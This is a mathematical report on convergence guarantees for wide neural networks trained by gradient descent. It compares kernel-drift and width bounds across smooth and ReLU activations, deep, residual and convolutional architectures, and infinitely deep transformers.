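For gradient descent, the bounds up to step k limit the movement up to step k + 1, so the proof needs no first-exit argument. The total movement is a sum instead of an integral. At the rate in the theorem, each step multiplies the length of the residual by at most √(1 − ηλ0/2), which is at most 1 − ηλ0/4. Summing the geometric series shows that each unit moves at most 4L√n |u(0)|/(λ0√m). This is twice the bound for gradient flow, because the theorem uses a slower rate that leaves room for second-order errors. The constant in the required width rises from 256 to 1,024.

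The second-order errors come from the curvature of the activation. In one step, unit r moves by at most ηL√n |u(k)|/√m, so w_r·x_i changes by some h of at most this size. Taylor's theorem gives

σ(z + h) = σ(z) + σ′(z)h + error, where |error| ≤ βh²/2.

Added over all units, the terms σ′(z)h change the residual by −ηK(k)u(k), the main term in the equation for a finite step. The errors add up to the remainder in that equation. Each unit's error is at most βη²L²n|u(k)|²/(2m). Adding m of them and multiplying by the output factor 1/√m gives the error in one output, and the vector of n outputs can be longer by a factor of √n. Therefore

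|remainder| ≤ βL²η² n^(3/2) |u(k)|²/(2√m).

The remainder shrinks like 1/√m. When the constant in the width is 1,024, the remainder is at most (ηλ0)²/64 times |u(k)|. The proof works if it is at most ηλ0/8 times |u(k)|, so any step size up to 8/λ0 keeps the remainder small enough.

Therefore, only the squared change in the outputs limits the step size to order λ0/n², and this change depends on the slope bound but not on the curvature bound.

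In 2019, Du and colleagues bounded the remainder for networks of any depth. Their bound lacks the factor 1/√m, so they made the remainder small by choosing a step size of order λ0/n². With one hidden layer and fixed output weights, the width needed for small kernel drift already makes the remainder negligible.

The table lists where the proof for one hidden layer uses each bound.

| Part of the proof | Slope bound L | Curvature bound β |
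|---|---|---|
| Initial outputs | Makes the activation grow at most linearly | Not used |
| Initial kernel matrix | Bounds each unit's contribution by L² | Not used |
| Speed of each unit | Proportional to L | Not used |
| Kernel drift for a given movement | Proportional to L | Proportional to β |
| Existence and uniqueness of gradient flow | Used | Used |
| Change in the outputs over one step | Proportional to L² | Not used |
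| Taylor remainder over one step | Proportional to L² | Proportional to β |

### The width in numbers

For the two inputs with the sine activation, suppose the labels are 1 and 0 and the hidden units start in pairs that make the initial output zero. The drift condition for gradient flow then requires about 122,000 units, compared with the 6,600 or so needed for the initial kernel matrix to be close enough to K. Each unit's weight vector moves by at most 0.022, while the average length of a two-dimensional Gaussian weight vector is 1.25.

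The width grows quickly with the number of examples. Take n = 16, λ0 = 0.05, L = β = 1 and |u(0)|² = 16, which corresponds to labels of ±1 and a zero initial output. The formula gives

m > 256 · 16³ · 16/0.05⁴ ≈ 2.7 × 10¹².

No unit in such a network moves by more than 0.0004.

Zhu's formal theorem requires an even greater width. He calculated the width that its drift condition requires for the hyperbolic tangent, using the median and the smallest λ0 from ten random draws of the inputs. For 16 inputs in 8 dimensions, the width is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons at the median λ0 and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ at the smallest. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, it is 1.0 × 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶. With 16 inputs and the smallest λ0, the theorem requires only 270 million neurons for the initial kernel matrix.

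With λ0 = 0.05 and the other values above, Zhu's condition gives 4.7 × 10¹⁵ neurons, which is 1,764 times the width for fixed output weights. In √m the ratio is 42, the product of three factors:

- 2, because the theorem guarantees a smallest eigenvalue of only λ0/4 during training, which gives the weights twice as long to move;
- 3, because the output weights also move and the proof lets them grow from 1 to as much as 2, which speeds up the hidden weights;
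- 7, because the kernel matrix now also changes through the output weights and through the values of the activation.

The proof allows more for the output weights than it needs to, since at this width they move by less than 0.0001. Keeping them close to 1 would make the required width about twelve times smaller.

Training the output weights also explains why Zhu needs a bounded activation. The speed of an output weight is proportional to the values σ(w_r·x_i), which have no upper limit for softplus or ReLU. For ReLU networks, Du and colleagues (2018) used the thin tails of the normal distribution to show that, with high probability, none of the nm initial values |w_r·x_i| exceeds 3√(log(mn/δ)). The width they require increases by a factor of log(m/δ).

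In the reference theorem, the output weights a_r start as Gaussian draws, so a few of them are large. Each hidden unit moves at a speed proportional to the size of its output weight, so no single constant C bounds the movement of every unit by C/√m. In 2019, Du and colleagues therefore bounded the root-mean-square movement over the units. Each unit's contribution to the kernel matrix also contains a_r², so they needed the sum of the fourth powers of the output weights to be of order m, which holds with high probability for Gaussian draws.

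### The same bound as curvature

The drift bound can also be expressed through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of one output with respect to all the weights. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, calculated it for a network with one-dimensional input, fixed output weights and one hidden layer. Inputs with several dimensions work in a similar way. Each unit contributes its own term to the output, so second derivatives that involve two different units are zero. The Hessian consists of one block for each unit,

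(1/√m) a_r σ″(w_r·x) x xᵀ,

and it stretches a vector by at most the largest factor among the blocks, which is at most β/√m for an input of length one. The squared length of the gradient is the average of σ′(w_r·x)² over the units, which does not shrink as the width grows. A wider network therefore has about the same gradient but less curvature.

Let D be the Euclidean distance that the full weight vector has moved. The gradient of each output has changed by at most βD/√m. An entry of the kernel matrix is the inner product of two gradients of length at most L, so it has changed by at most 2LβD/√m. Since D is at most √m·R, this gives the same drift bound as before.

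The distance D that the weights move cannot shrink to zero as the network becomes wider, because correcting an initial error of u_i(0) with a gradient of length at most L requires a distance of at least |u_i(0)|/L. Individual weights do move less in a wider network, by an amount of order 1/√m, but the combined distance stays about the same. The kernel matrix stays nearly constant because the curvature over that distance decreases. Liu and colleagues therefore argued that small weight changes alone do not explain the near-constancy.

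They also proved that the kernel is exactly constant only if the output is a linear function of the weights. The convergence theorem requires much less than exact constancy. By Taylor's theorem, the output differs from its linear approximation at initialisation by at most βD²/(2√m). At the minimum width for gradient flow, with D = √m·R, this bound equals |u(0)|/(8√n), which is 0.125 when the labels are ±1 and the initial output is zero. Replacing D with the smaller displacement √S would reduce the bound to about 0.0001 for the 16 inputs.

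The low curvature depends on the linear output layer. Liu and colleagues considered applying a further non-linear function φ to the output f. The Hessian then contains the additional term φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ, which does not shrink with the width, and each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix is multiplied by φ′(f)². For example, if φ is the hyperbolic tangent and training raises φ(f) from 0 to 0.9, this factor falls from 1 to 0.036, even in an infinitely wide network. Such a network can still train successfully, and Liu and colleagues constructed wide networks that provably converge although their kernel matrix changes considerably.

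For deep networks with a linear output layer and Gaussian initial weights, it has been proved that the Hessian is still of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, within any fixed distance of the initial weights. The constants grow with depth.

### Measuring movement by its largest part

These curvature bounds use Euclidean length. Zhu pointed out that the Hessian behaves very differently under the maximum norm, which measures a change in the weights by the largest change in any single unit's weight vector or output weight. When both layers are trained, the second derivative of the output along a change (δa, δw) contains the term

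(2/√m) Σ_r δa_r σ′(w_r·x)(δw_r·x).

At w_r = 0, let every δa_r be 1 and every δw_r be x, where the input x has length one. This change has size 1 in the maximum norm. For the hyperbolic tangent, each of the m terms in the sum equals 1, so the expression equals 2√m. The Hessian therefore grows like √m in this norm but shrinks like 1/√m in the Euclidean norm. The rates differ because a change of size 1 in every unit has a Euclidean length of order √m, and the second derivative scales with the square of that length.

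Fixing the output weights removes this term, but the total can still be of order √m. This can happen if only the units with positive a_r σ″(w_r·x) move, because their contributions then add up without cancelling.

Zhu combined the maximum-norm Hessian with a movement bound that does not depend on the width. The resulting bound on the linearisation error grows like √m, so it is useless for wide networks. He noted that only the proof method fails, and the network may still stay close to its linear approximation. His own convergence theorem contains a stronger movement bound, of order 1/√m for each unit. Squaring it and multiplying by √m gives an error of order 1/√m, so the maximum norm also works with this bound.

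Zhu's Lean code contains a maximum-norm version of the linearisation theorem that assumes a Hessian of order 1/√m. The theorem's proof checks in Lean, but near weights where the activation has a non-zero slope, this assumption cannot hold with a constant independent of the width. Zhu therefore relies on a Euclidean version, for which he proved the Hessian bound in Lean. This version still assumes that the residual decays exponentially. The main convergence theorem proves such decay, but in the maximum norm, and Zhu has not yet combined the two results in Lean.

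## ReLU and other activations outside the conditions

The drift bound for smooth activations does not apply to ReLU because ReLU's slope jumps at zero. Wide ReLU networks still converge linearly, because the hidden weights affect the kernel matrix only by determining which units are active, and a small movement of the weights switches few units on or off.

### Counting the units that can switch

The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1, so with output weights fixed at +1 or −1, the entry K_ij(t) is x_i·x_j times the share of units active on both inputs. This entry changes only when a unit switches on or off for x_i or x_j.

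A unit switches for x_i when its pre-activation w_r·x_i changes sign. If the unit has moved by at most R and x_i has length one, the pre-activation has changed by at most R. Only units that start with |w_r(0)·x_i| ≤ R can switch. With Gaussian weights, w_r(0)·x_i is a standard normal variable, whose density never exceeds 1/√(2π). The interval from −R to R has length 2R, so

P(|w_r(0)·x_i| ≤ R) ≤ 2R/√(2π) ≈ 0.8R.

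This is an anti-concentration bound: it limits how much probability can gather near a single value.

Each entry involves two inputs, so on average it changes by at most 4R/√(2π), or about 1.6R. The bound for a smooth activation with slope at most 1 and curvature at most β is 2βR, so the average bound for ReLU matches the smooth bound with β of about 0.8. In a ReLU network, however, the change comes from a few units whose slopes switch between 0 and 1, rather than from slight changes in every unit's slope, as in a smooth network.

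The count includes every unit that could switch and depends only on the initial weights, so it applies to all weights within distance R of the start at once. This includes the trained weights, which depend on the random draw.

The argument can fail if the initial weights are random signs. For the input (1, 1)/√2 and weights of ±1, w·x is zero with probability ½, so an arbitrarily small change in the weights can switch half the units.

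In their 2018 simulations with 1,000 random inputs, Du and colleagues found that the share of unit–input pairs whose sign differed from the start fell as the width increased. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a high-dimensional regression setting in which no signs change after the first step. From then on, each unit's update is the same as in gradient descent for linear regression.

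### From n⁶ to n⁴

To bound the change in the whole matrix, Du and colleagues added up the absolute changes in all n² entries. The expected sum is at most 4n²R/√(2π). By Markov's inequality, the sum is at most 1/δ times this bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The spectral norm of the change is no larger than the sum, so it stays below λ0/4 if R is at most a constant times δλ0/n².

Each unit moves by at most 2√n |u(0)|/(λ0√m), as in the smooth case. The width must therefore be at least of order n⁵|u(0)|²/(λ0⁴δ²). Since the earlier bound on |u(0)|² is of order n/δ, this width is of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³).

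The 2019 theorem for smooth activations requires a width m of order n⁴/λ0⁴, which is smaller than the 2018 requirement for ReLU by a factor of n². The difference comes from a better matrix bound, not from smoothness. When every entry of the matrix changes by at most s, the 2019 proof bounds the drift by ns, whereas the 2018 proof uses the sum of the changes, which can be n²s. The looser bound increases the required √m by a factor of n, and therefore m by n².

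Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, removed the extra factor. They bounded the drift by the square root of the sum of squared entries, and they replaced Markov's inequality with Bernstein's, which gives much smaller failure probabilities for averages of independent terms. Every entry changes by at most 3R, except with probability n²e^(−mR/10), so the drift is at most 3nR. (The bound in their lemma is 2nR, but the proof gives 3nR, which doesn't change the exponents.) This reduces the required width for ReLU to order n⁴/λ0⁴, up to logarithmic factors in n/δ.

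Bernstein's inequality mainly improves the dependence on δ. Applying Markov's inequality to the sum of squares would already give n⁴/(λ0⁴δ²).

The constants are similar too. In a very wide network, the share of units that can switch is close to its expected value, so the drift is at most about 1.6nR. Gradient flow then requires

m > 163 n³ |u(0)|²/λ0⁴,

compared with a constant of 256 for a smooth activation with L = β = 1. For the earlier example with 16 inputs, λ0 = 0.05 and |u(0)|² = 16, ReLU needs 1.7 × 10¹² units and the smooth activation 2.7 × 10¹². At that width, no ReLU unit moves by more than 0.0005, and only about 0.04% of the units can switch for any given input. The 2018 argument would require 4 × 10¹⁸ units for δ = 0.01.

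For one hidden layer and a given λ0, smoothness therefore does not lower the required power of n. Comparing activations at equal λ0 even favours the smooth ones, because their λ0 is usually smaller when inputs are close together.

### A finite step across the kink

In gradient descent, a unit can cross the kink during a step. Both ReLU proofs deal with this by dividing the units into two groups for each input. Units that start far enough from zero cannot cross the kink, so their output on that input is linear in their weights throughout training and contributes no Taylor remainder. The other units make up a share of order R, and the bounded slope limits how much each of them can change the output.

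In Song and Yang's version, one step multiplies the squared length of the residual by at most

1 − ηλ0 + 16ηnR + η²n².

The proof uses R = λ0/(64n) and η = λ0/(4n²). Each of the last two terms is then ηλ0/4, which leaves the familiar factor 1 − ηλ0/2.

The term 16ηnR comes from the units that may switch, and it is proportional to η. For a smooth activation, the remainder is proportional to η², so a smaller step makes it negligible compared with the progress. With ReLU, a smaller step does not have this effect, so R itself has to be small, which requires a wide network.

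### Deep ReLU networks

In a deep network, a ReLU unit can switch on or off even if its own weights stay fixed, because the layers below it change. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) controlled this effect for ReLU networks with H hidden layers and squared loss. They trained the weights between hidden layers and fixed the first and last weight matrices.

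They assume that any two inputs are at least φ apart. (They write δ for this distance, but in this report δ denotes the failure probability.) All inputs have length one and a last coordinate of 1/√2, which acts as a bias and rules out opposite inputs. This condition is thus a quantitative version of the non-parallel assumption, and φ takes the place of λ0 in the bounds.

The proof first shows that the gradient is large whenever the loss is large. It uses ReLU's kink, which makes the kernel matrix harder to control but here helps to separate the examples. The proof takes the example with the largest error and looks for units that are close to switching for that example but not for any other. About a φ/n fraction of the units qualify. A tiny random part of such a unit's initial weights determines whether the unit is active or inactive on the chosen example, without changing whether it is active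 on the others. In at least one of these two cases, the other examples cannot cancel the chosen example's contribution to the gradient. This gives a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with a constant of order φ/n².

The next step bounds the number of units that switch. Let ω be the change in a layer's weight matrix relative to its initial size. ω limits the total movement of the layer, but some units may move much more than others. For any threshold s, about a share s of the units starts within s of zero. Of the rest, at most a share ω²/s² can move far enough to switch. The two shares balance at s = ω^(2/3), so at most a share of about ω^(2/3) of the units switches. The relative change in the gradient is the square root of this share, ω^(1/3).

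The large exponents in the result follow from this cube root. Leaving out depth and logarithms, Allen-Zhu and colleagues need nω^(1/3) to be below φ/n², so that the errors from switching stay smaller than the progress. This means that ω must be below φ³/n⁹. They bound the actual movement by ω ≈ n³/(φ√m), so √m must be at least n¹²/φ⁴. With depth included, the width in the latest version of the paper is

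n²⁴H¹²/φ⁸

for a network with one output, up to constants and logarithms. Gradient descent then reaches a loss of ε in about (n⁶H²/φ²)·log(1/ε) steps.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute most of these powers to the non-smoothness of ReLU, and say they did not try to optimise the exponents. If the gradient changed in proportion to ω, as it does for a smooth activation, the same calculation would give n¹²/φ⁴ before the depth factors, halving the exponents in this proof.

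For the same ReLU networks, Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, proved a larger lower bound on the gradient and a tighter bound on the distance the weights travel. These bounds cut the required width even more, to n⁸H¹²/φ⁴, and the number of steps to (n²H²/φ)·log(1/ε). The power of n in the width fell by 16 without any change to the activation, so most of the original exponent came from loose estimates.

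Zou and Gu showed that, for one hidden layer, λ0 > 0 exactly when the inputs are separated, and that λ0 is then at least a constant times φ/n². Substituting this bound into the 2018 width requirement of n⁶/λ0⁴ gives n¹⁴/φ⁴. The power series gives a stronger bound, with λ0 of at least order φ/√(log n). Substituting that into Song and Yang's n⁴/λ0⁴ gives a width of about n⁴/φ⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

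*Gradient descent optimizes over-parameterized deep ReLU networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2019) studies binary classification with the logistic loss. Its proof requires a distance of at least φ only between inputs with different labels, so two images of the same class can be arbitrarily close. This allows for the slightly altered copies of training images that practitioners often add.

The weaker condition is possible because the logistic loss always pushes the outputs of one class in the same direction, so the contributions of two nearby images from that class reinforce each other. With squared loss, one output can be too high and the other too low, so their contributions can nearly cancel.

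A width of order n¹⁴H¹⁶/φ⁴, again up to logarithmic factors, is enough to classify every training example correctly. To push the logistic loss below ε, Zou and colleagues need an additional width of order n¹²H¹⁶/(φ⁴ε). Unlike the width for squared loss, this additional width grows without limit as ε tends to zero.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) still uses lemmas from Allen-Zhu and colleagues to show that outputs and activation patterns change little near initialisation.

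The kink also seems to interfere little with training in networks far outside these bounds. Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR10 and plotted the loss around the current weights at six points during training. The weights had moved beyond the region the theory covers, but following the negative gradient still lowered the loss.

### Common activations

The table gives the largest absolute slope and curvature of several activations. The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) uses Φ, the distribution function of the standard normal. SwiGLU, common in language models, multiplies the SiLU of one weighted sum of the inputs by a second weighted sum.

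| Activation | Formula | Largest slope | Largest curvature | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | log(1 + e^z) | 1 | 0.25 | Lipschitz and smooth |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.25 | 0.10 | Lipschitz and smooth |
| Tanh | tanh z | 1 | 0.77 | Lipschitz and smooth |
| GELU | z Φ(z) | 1.13 | 0.80 | Lipschitz and smooth |
| SiLU, or swish | z/(1 + e^(−z)) | 1.10 | 0.50 | Lipschitz and smooth |
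| ELU | z if z > 0, otherwise e^z − 1 | 1 | 1 | Lipschitz and smooth |
| ReLU | max(z, 0) | 1 | None: the slope jumps | Lipschitz only |
| Squared ReLU | max(z, 0)² | Unbounded | 2 | Smooth only |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(w·x)(v·x) | Unbounded | Unbounded | Neither |

The first five activations are also analytic and not polynomials, so the reference theorem covers them. ELU is not analytic, but its slope is Lipschitz, so the smooth drift bound applies to it.

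### Which failures matter near the start

If the weights stay near their start, an unbounded slope causes little difficulty. A squared ReLU network with 10¹² units and 16 inputs of length one has 1.6 × 10¹³ initial pre-activations, and with probability at least 99%, none exceeds 8.4 in absolute value. The slope 2z is then at most about 17 throughout the network, and a weight movement far below 1 barely changes this. In general, the largest slope grows like √(log(nm/δ)), so the drift argument still works if we replace the constant L with this quantity, which raises the required width by a power of a logarithm. Panigrahi and colleagues similarly remark that only the activation's derivatives at inputs within about √(log m) of zero matter for their eigenvalue bounds.

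The same reasoning applies to SwiGLU. Both of its weighted sums are normally distributed at initialisation, so the slopes and curvatures near the start are at most of logarithmic size. The reference theorem does not cover SwiGLU directly, because each unit has two weight vectors and the kernel matrix has a different form. A separate proof would be needed that the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is positive.

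Keeping the weights near their initial values does not fix two other failures. The first can occur with low-degree polynomial activations, which can make λ0 zero. Without the SiLU, each SwiGLU unit computes (w·x)(v·x), and the network has the same limit on the number of inputs it can fit as one with the square activation.

The second is a jump in the activation itself, as in a step function that returns 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the gradient with respect to the hidden weights is zero and gradient descent can train only the output weights. ReLU avoids this problem because it is continuous and only its slope jumps.

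When the weights are far from their initial values, the bounds based on the initial pre-activations no longer hold. The slopes of squared ReLU and SwiGLU can grow with the weights. Larger slopes increase the squared change in the outputs over one step, so a step size that was safe at the beginning may become too large. ReLU's slope never exceeds 1, but many of its units can switch on or off, and the kernel matrix may no longer resemble the initial one.

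## The cost of depth in three architectures

In a deep network, changing one layer's weights also changes the inputs to every layer above it. Du and colleagues analysed this effect in 2019 for fully connected networks, residual networks and convolutional residual networks. The width they require for convergence grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers H for fully connected networks, and polynomially for both residual types.

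### The kernel of the last hidden layer

A fully connected network starts from x⁽⁰⁾ = x and computes

x⁽ʰ⁾ = √(c_σ/m) σ(W⁽ʰ⁾x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾) for h = 1, …, H, and f(x) = a·x⁽ᴴ⁾,

where σ acts on each entry separately. The constant c_σ, defined earlier as 1/E[σ(z)²] for a standard normal z, keeps the signal at a steady length. Without it, each ReLU layer would halve the squared length.

The kernel matrix is a sum of H + 1 matrices, one for each set of weights. Du and colleagues kept only the matrix for the last hidden layer, since the others can only raise the smallest eigenvalue. Its entries are

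(x_i⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾·x_j⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾) (c_σ/m) Σ_r a_r² σ′(w_r·x_i⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾) σ′(w_r·x_j⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾).

This is the formula for one hidden layer, with the outputs of layer H − 1 in place of the inputs. Its population version is the matrix K defined earlier by recursion through the layers. (The published definition takes the covariances in the final step from layer H − 2 instead of layer H − 1.)

In all three theorems, the bound on the loss has the same form as with one hidden layer, but λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of that architecture's K. The table gives the width term that controls kernel drift and the largest permitted step size, up to constants. Here p is the number of patches into which a convolutional layer divides an image.

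| Architecture | Width | Step size |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2^O(H) · n⁴/λ0⁴ | λ0/(n² · 2^O(H)) |
| Residual | n⁴/(λ0⁴H⁶) | λ0H²/n² |
| Convolutional residual | n⁴/(λ0⁴H⁶) · poly(p) | λ0H²/(n² · poly(p)) |

Here 2^O(H) means 2 raised to at most a constant times H, and poly(p) means some fixed power of p. As with one hidden layer, further terms keep the initial outputs moderate and the initial kernel matrix close to K.

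### How an error grows from layer to layer

Du and colleagues point out that a bound on each unit's movement may fail in deeper networks, so they bound R, the root-mean-square movement of the units in a layer. R is the Frobenius norm of the change in the layer's weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by √m.

An average is enough because the kernel matrix depends on sums over units. The matrix drifts because the outputs of layer H − 1, the slopes in layer H, and the output weights all change. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each contribution to the drift by a constant times R, times a factor for how much the lower layers amplify the change.

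To find this factor, let D_h be the distance that x⁽ʰ⁾ has moved since the start of training. It moves because its own weights have changed and because its input has changed, so

D_h ≤ A·D_{h−1} + B·R

for constants A and B. A random m-by-m Gaussian matrix stretches some vectors by about 2√m. Du and colleagues allow this to double during training, which gives A = 4√c_σ·L, where L is the bound on the activation's slope. For softplus, A is about 4.2. Applying the inequality H times gives a bound of order A^H·R.

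The same matrices appear in the gradients of the lower layers, so the bound on R contains another factor A^H:

R ≤ constant · A^H n/(λ0√m).

The drift is at most of order n·A^H·R and must stay below λ0/4, so the width must be at least of order A^(4H) n⁴/λ0⁴. For softplus, each additional layer multiplies this width by about 300, even if λ0 stays the same.

### Whether the exponential factor is real

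Du and colleagues do not claim that fully connected networks must depend exponentially on H. They suggest that specific activations such as ReLU, with careful initialisation, may avoid this dependence.

A is a worst-case factor, and a typical change grows much less. If a small change v in a wide layer's input is perpendicular to the input and independent of the layer's weights, the squared length of the resulting change in the output is close to c_σE[σ′(z)²]·|v|². The typical factor per layer is therefore √(c_σE[σ′(z)²]). The table compares this factor with the worst case at the initial weights, 2√c_σ·L, and gives λ0 for two inputs 60 degrees apart.

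| Activation | Worst-case factor | Typical factor | λ0, H = 1 | λ0, H = 2 | λ0, H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 3.0 | 1.15 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 2.8 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Softplus | 2.1 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.055 | 0.018 |

For ReLU, a typical change neither grows nor shrinks from layer to layer, and λ0 falls slowly with depth. The proofs for deep ReLU networks therefore require a width that grows only as a power of the depth H, so the caution was justified for this activation.

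For sine, the exponential growth actually occurs. Gradients grow by the same typical factor as they pass back through the layers. With 50 layers, the squared gradient of an output with respect to the first layer's weights is about 800,000. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at least that large, so a stable step size must shrink exponentially with depth.

Softplus has the opposite problem. Changes shrink with depth, but so do the differences between inputs, and λ0 falls by a factor of about three per layer. At ten layers it is about 0.000006. Because the required width contains the factor 1/λ0⁴, each layer multiplies the width by about 100, in addition to the explicit factor 2^O(H). Including the other layers' contributions to the kernel matrix does not prevent this, because the separation they provide between the two inputs shrinks at the same rate.

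St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied ReLU networks whose depth grows much more slowly than their width. As depth increases, the full normalised kernel matrix approaches an invertible matrix, so the network can still fit the training data, but its predictions no longer distinguish between new inputs. They proved that choosing the depth and stopping time to suit the number of examples avoids this collapse.

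Their review also covers networks whose depth is large relative to their width. Hanin and Nica (2020) and Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) found that the kernel's variance across random draws then far exceeds its mean. The width must therefore grow with depth for K to describe an individual network, even without an exponential factor.

### Residual networks

A residual network adds each layer's result to its input through a skip connection. In the version that Du and colleagues analysed, the first layer is as before, and for h = 2, …, H

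x⁽ʰ⁾ = x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ + (c_res/(H√m)) σ(W⁽ʰ⁾x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾),

where c_res is a constant between 0 and 1. Standard residual networks usually have a skip connection every two layers instead of every layer. In practice, a small initialisation of the branches has a similar effect to the explicit factor 1/H.

An error now passes through the skip connection unchanged, and the branch adds only a fraction of order 1/H of it. Over H layers it grows by at most

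(1 + C/H)^H ≤ e^C,

which does not depend on H. With c_res = ½, a slope bound of 1 and the same allowance for the weights as before, C is 2 and the error grows by a factor of at most 7.4. In a fully connected softplus network with 50 layers, the corresponding bound is about 10³¹.

This bound depends on scaling the branches by 1/H. With a constant scale, it would again be exponential in H. With a scale of 1/√H, the worst case would be e^(C√H), although independent random branches would usually keep the error moderate.

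The population kernel now depends on the average b_i of the rescaled entries √m·x_i⁽ʰ⁾, as well as on inner products. For h = 2, …, H − 1, the recursion is

- K⁽ʰ⁾_ij = K⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾_ij + (c_res/H)(b_i E[σ(q)] + b_j E[σ(p)]) + (c_res²/H²) E[σ(p)σ(q)]
- b_i⁽ʰ⁾ = b_i⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ + (c_res/H) E[σ(p)]

where b_i and b_j in the first line belong to layer h − 1, and p and q are again centred normal variables with covariances from the preceding matrix. This follows the general definition in the paper's appendix; the version in its main text has misprints. The last hidden layer gives

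K_ij = (c_res²/H²) K⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾_ij E[σ′(p)σ′(q)].

The rest of the expression changes little with depth, so λ0 is of order 1/H². Substituting this into the width gives

n⁴/(λ0⁴H⁶) = n⁴ · H⁸/H⁶ = n⁴H²,

the figure that Du and colleagues quote when they compare their result with others. The permitted step size becomes of order 1/n², and ηλ0 of order 1/(n²H²), so the loss falls to a fraction ε of its initial value in about n²H²·log(1/ε) steps. Their comparison lists n²·log(1/ε), without the factor H².

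The theorem also requires a width of n² log(Hn/δ)/λ0² to bring the initial kernel matrix close to K. Substituting for λ0 gives n²H⁴ log(Hn/δ), which exceeds n⁴H² once H is larger than about n. The requirement is stricter than necessary because the sampling error in the matrix has the same small factor 1/H² as the matrix itself.

The proof has a gap that affects the power of H. It bounds the movement of all the weights with a factor 1/H, but the first layer and the output weights are outside the scaled branches, so their gradients don't have this factor. Without the factor, the argument gives a width of n⁴/(λ0⁴H⁴), or n⁴H⁴ after substituting for λ0, and a step size of order λ0/n². The dependence on H is still polynomial.

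Most of this dependence comes from keeping only the last hidden layer's matrix. The matrix for the output weights has entries x_i⁽ᴴ⁾·x_j⁽ᴴ⁾, without the factor 1/H². Its population version is the covariance matrix of the rescaled entries plus the matrix with entries b_i b_j. Each branch is independent of the layers below, so it can only add to the covariance. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least that of the first layer's covariance matrix. That eigenvalue does not depend on H and is positive under the theorem's conditions on the inputs and activation.

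λ_out denotes this lower bound. For gradient flow, repeating the movement and drift bounds with the output weights' matrix gives a required width of order n⁴/λ_out⁴. The depth H affects the required width only through log H, which appears in a separate condition for the initial matrix.

### Convolutional residual networks

A convolutional layer gathers the values around each position of an image into a patch, multiplies every patch by the same weight matrix and applies the activation. In the network that Du and colleagues analysed, each layer has m channels, meaning m values at each of p positions, and the branches again have scale 1/H. The output is a weighted sum of all the values in the last layer.

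Since the patches share weights, the gradient for one image is a sum over its patches, and each kernel entry is a sum over pairs of patches from two images. Two CIFAR10 images with a patch at each of the 1,024 pixels have about a million such pairs. The whole image also has length one, so an individual patch can be very short and produce a weak signal. These effects add powers of p to the width and the step size, but the theorem does not specify the exponents.

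The depth dependence comes from the same calculation as for residual networks. The printed theorem also contains a width term n⁴/(λ0⁴H²), which would dominate n⁴/(λ0⁴H⁶). The lemmas require only n²/(λ0²H²) at that point, so the fourth powers appear to be a misprint. The movement bound has the same gap here.

### Transformers of infinite depth and width

Transformers also use skip connections, but their attention layers let the inputs interact. These inputs are vectors called tokens, which together represent a text or an image. For each token x, an attention head computes a weighted average of the tokens y and multiplies it by a matrix V. The weight on y is proportional to exp((Qx + v)·y), where Q is a matrix and v is a vector. Q, v and V are all trained. A layer averages the outputs of many heads and adds the result to x.

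Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, analysed gradient flow in the limit of infinitely many layers and heads. In this limit, branches of scale 1/H turn the sequence of layers into a differential equation with depth as the time variable. Each token's motion depends on the other tokens, so their equations are coupled.

Each layer has its own tangent kernel. Instead of keeping one layer, the proof averages the smallest eigenvalues over the whole depth. If this average stays at or above λ > 0 throughout training, and the mean squared size of the weights stays bounded, then

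loss(t) ≤ e^(−Cλt/n) · loss(0),

where the loss is the average over the n examples. Barboni and colleagues prove this implication but assume both conditions. They acknowledge that the eigenvalue condition is hard to guarantee before training, and suggest that it could be checked numerically while training runs.

A further theorem requires a positive eigenvalue only at the start, using just the part of the kernel that comes from V. In return, it needs

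loss(0) < Cλ³/n³,

where λ now refers to the initial value. The loss falls at a rate of order λ/n, which limits the distance the weights travel to order √(n·loss(0)/λ). Over that distance, the eigenvalue can fall by at most n times the distance, up to a constant. The condition on the initial loss keeps this fall below λ/2.

The theorem for wide fully connected networks allows an initial loss of order n, summed over the examples, because large width keeps the kernel stable. The transformer theorem instead requires a small initial loss. With 1,000 examples, the average loss must start below Cλ³ · 10⁻⁹.

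Barboni and colleagues also prove that the initial eigenvalue is positive in an important case. They set V = 0 at the start, so that every layer leaves the tokens unchanged, and assume a sufficiently varied distribution of Q and v. For finite sets of at least two tokens, the eigenvalue is then positive if no difference between two tokens in one example equals a difference between two tokens in another. This condition holds with probability one if the tokens are independent draws from a distribution with a density.

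Text can violate this condition, because two passages may contain the same pair of words at the same positions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the eigenvalue may still be positive. But it is zero if, for example, every input has only one token, or one input's tokens are a shifted copy of another's.

Starting from V = 0 also makes the small-loss condition very restrictive. The network then outputs its input token, so the initial squared loss is small only if the targets are close to the inputs.

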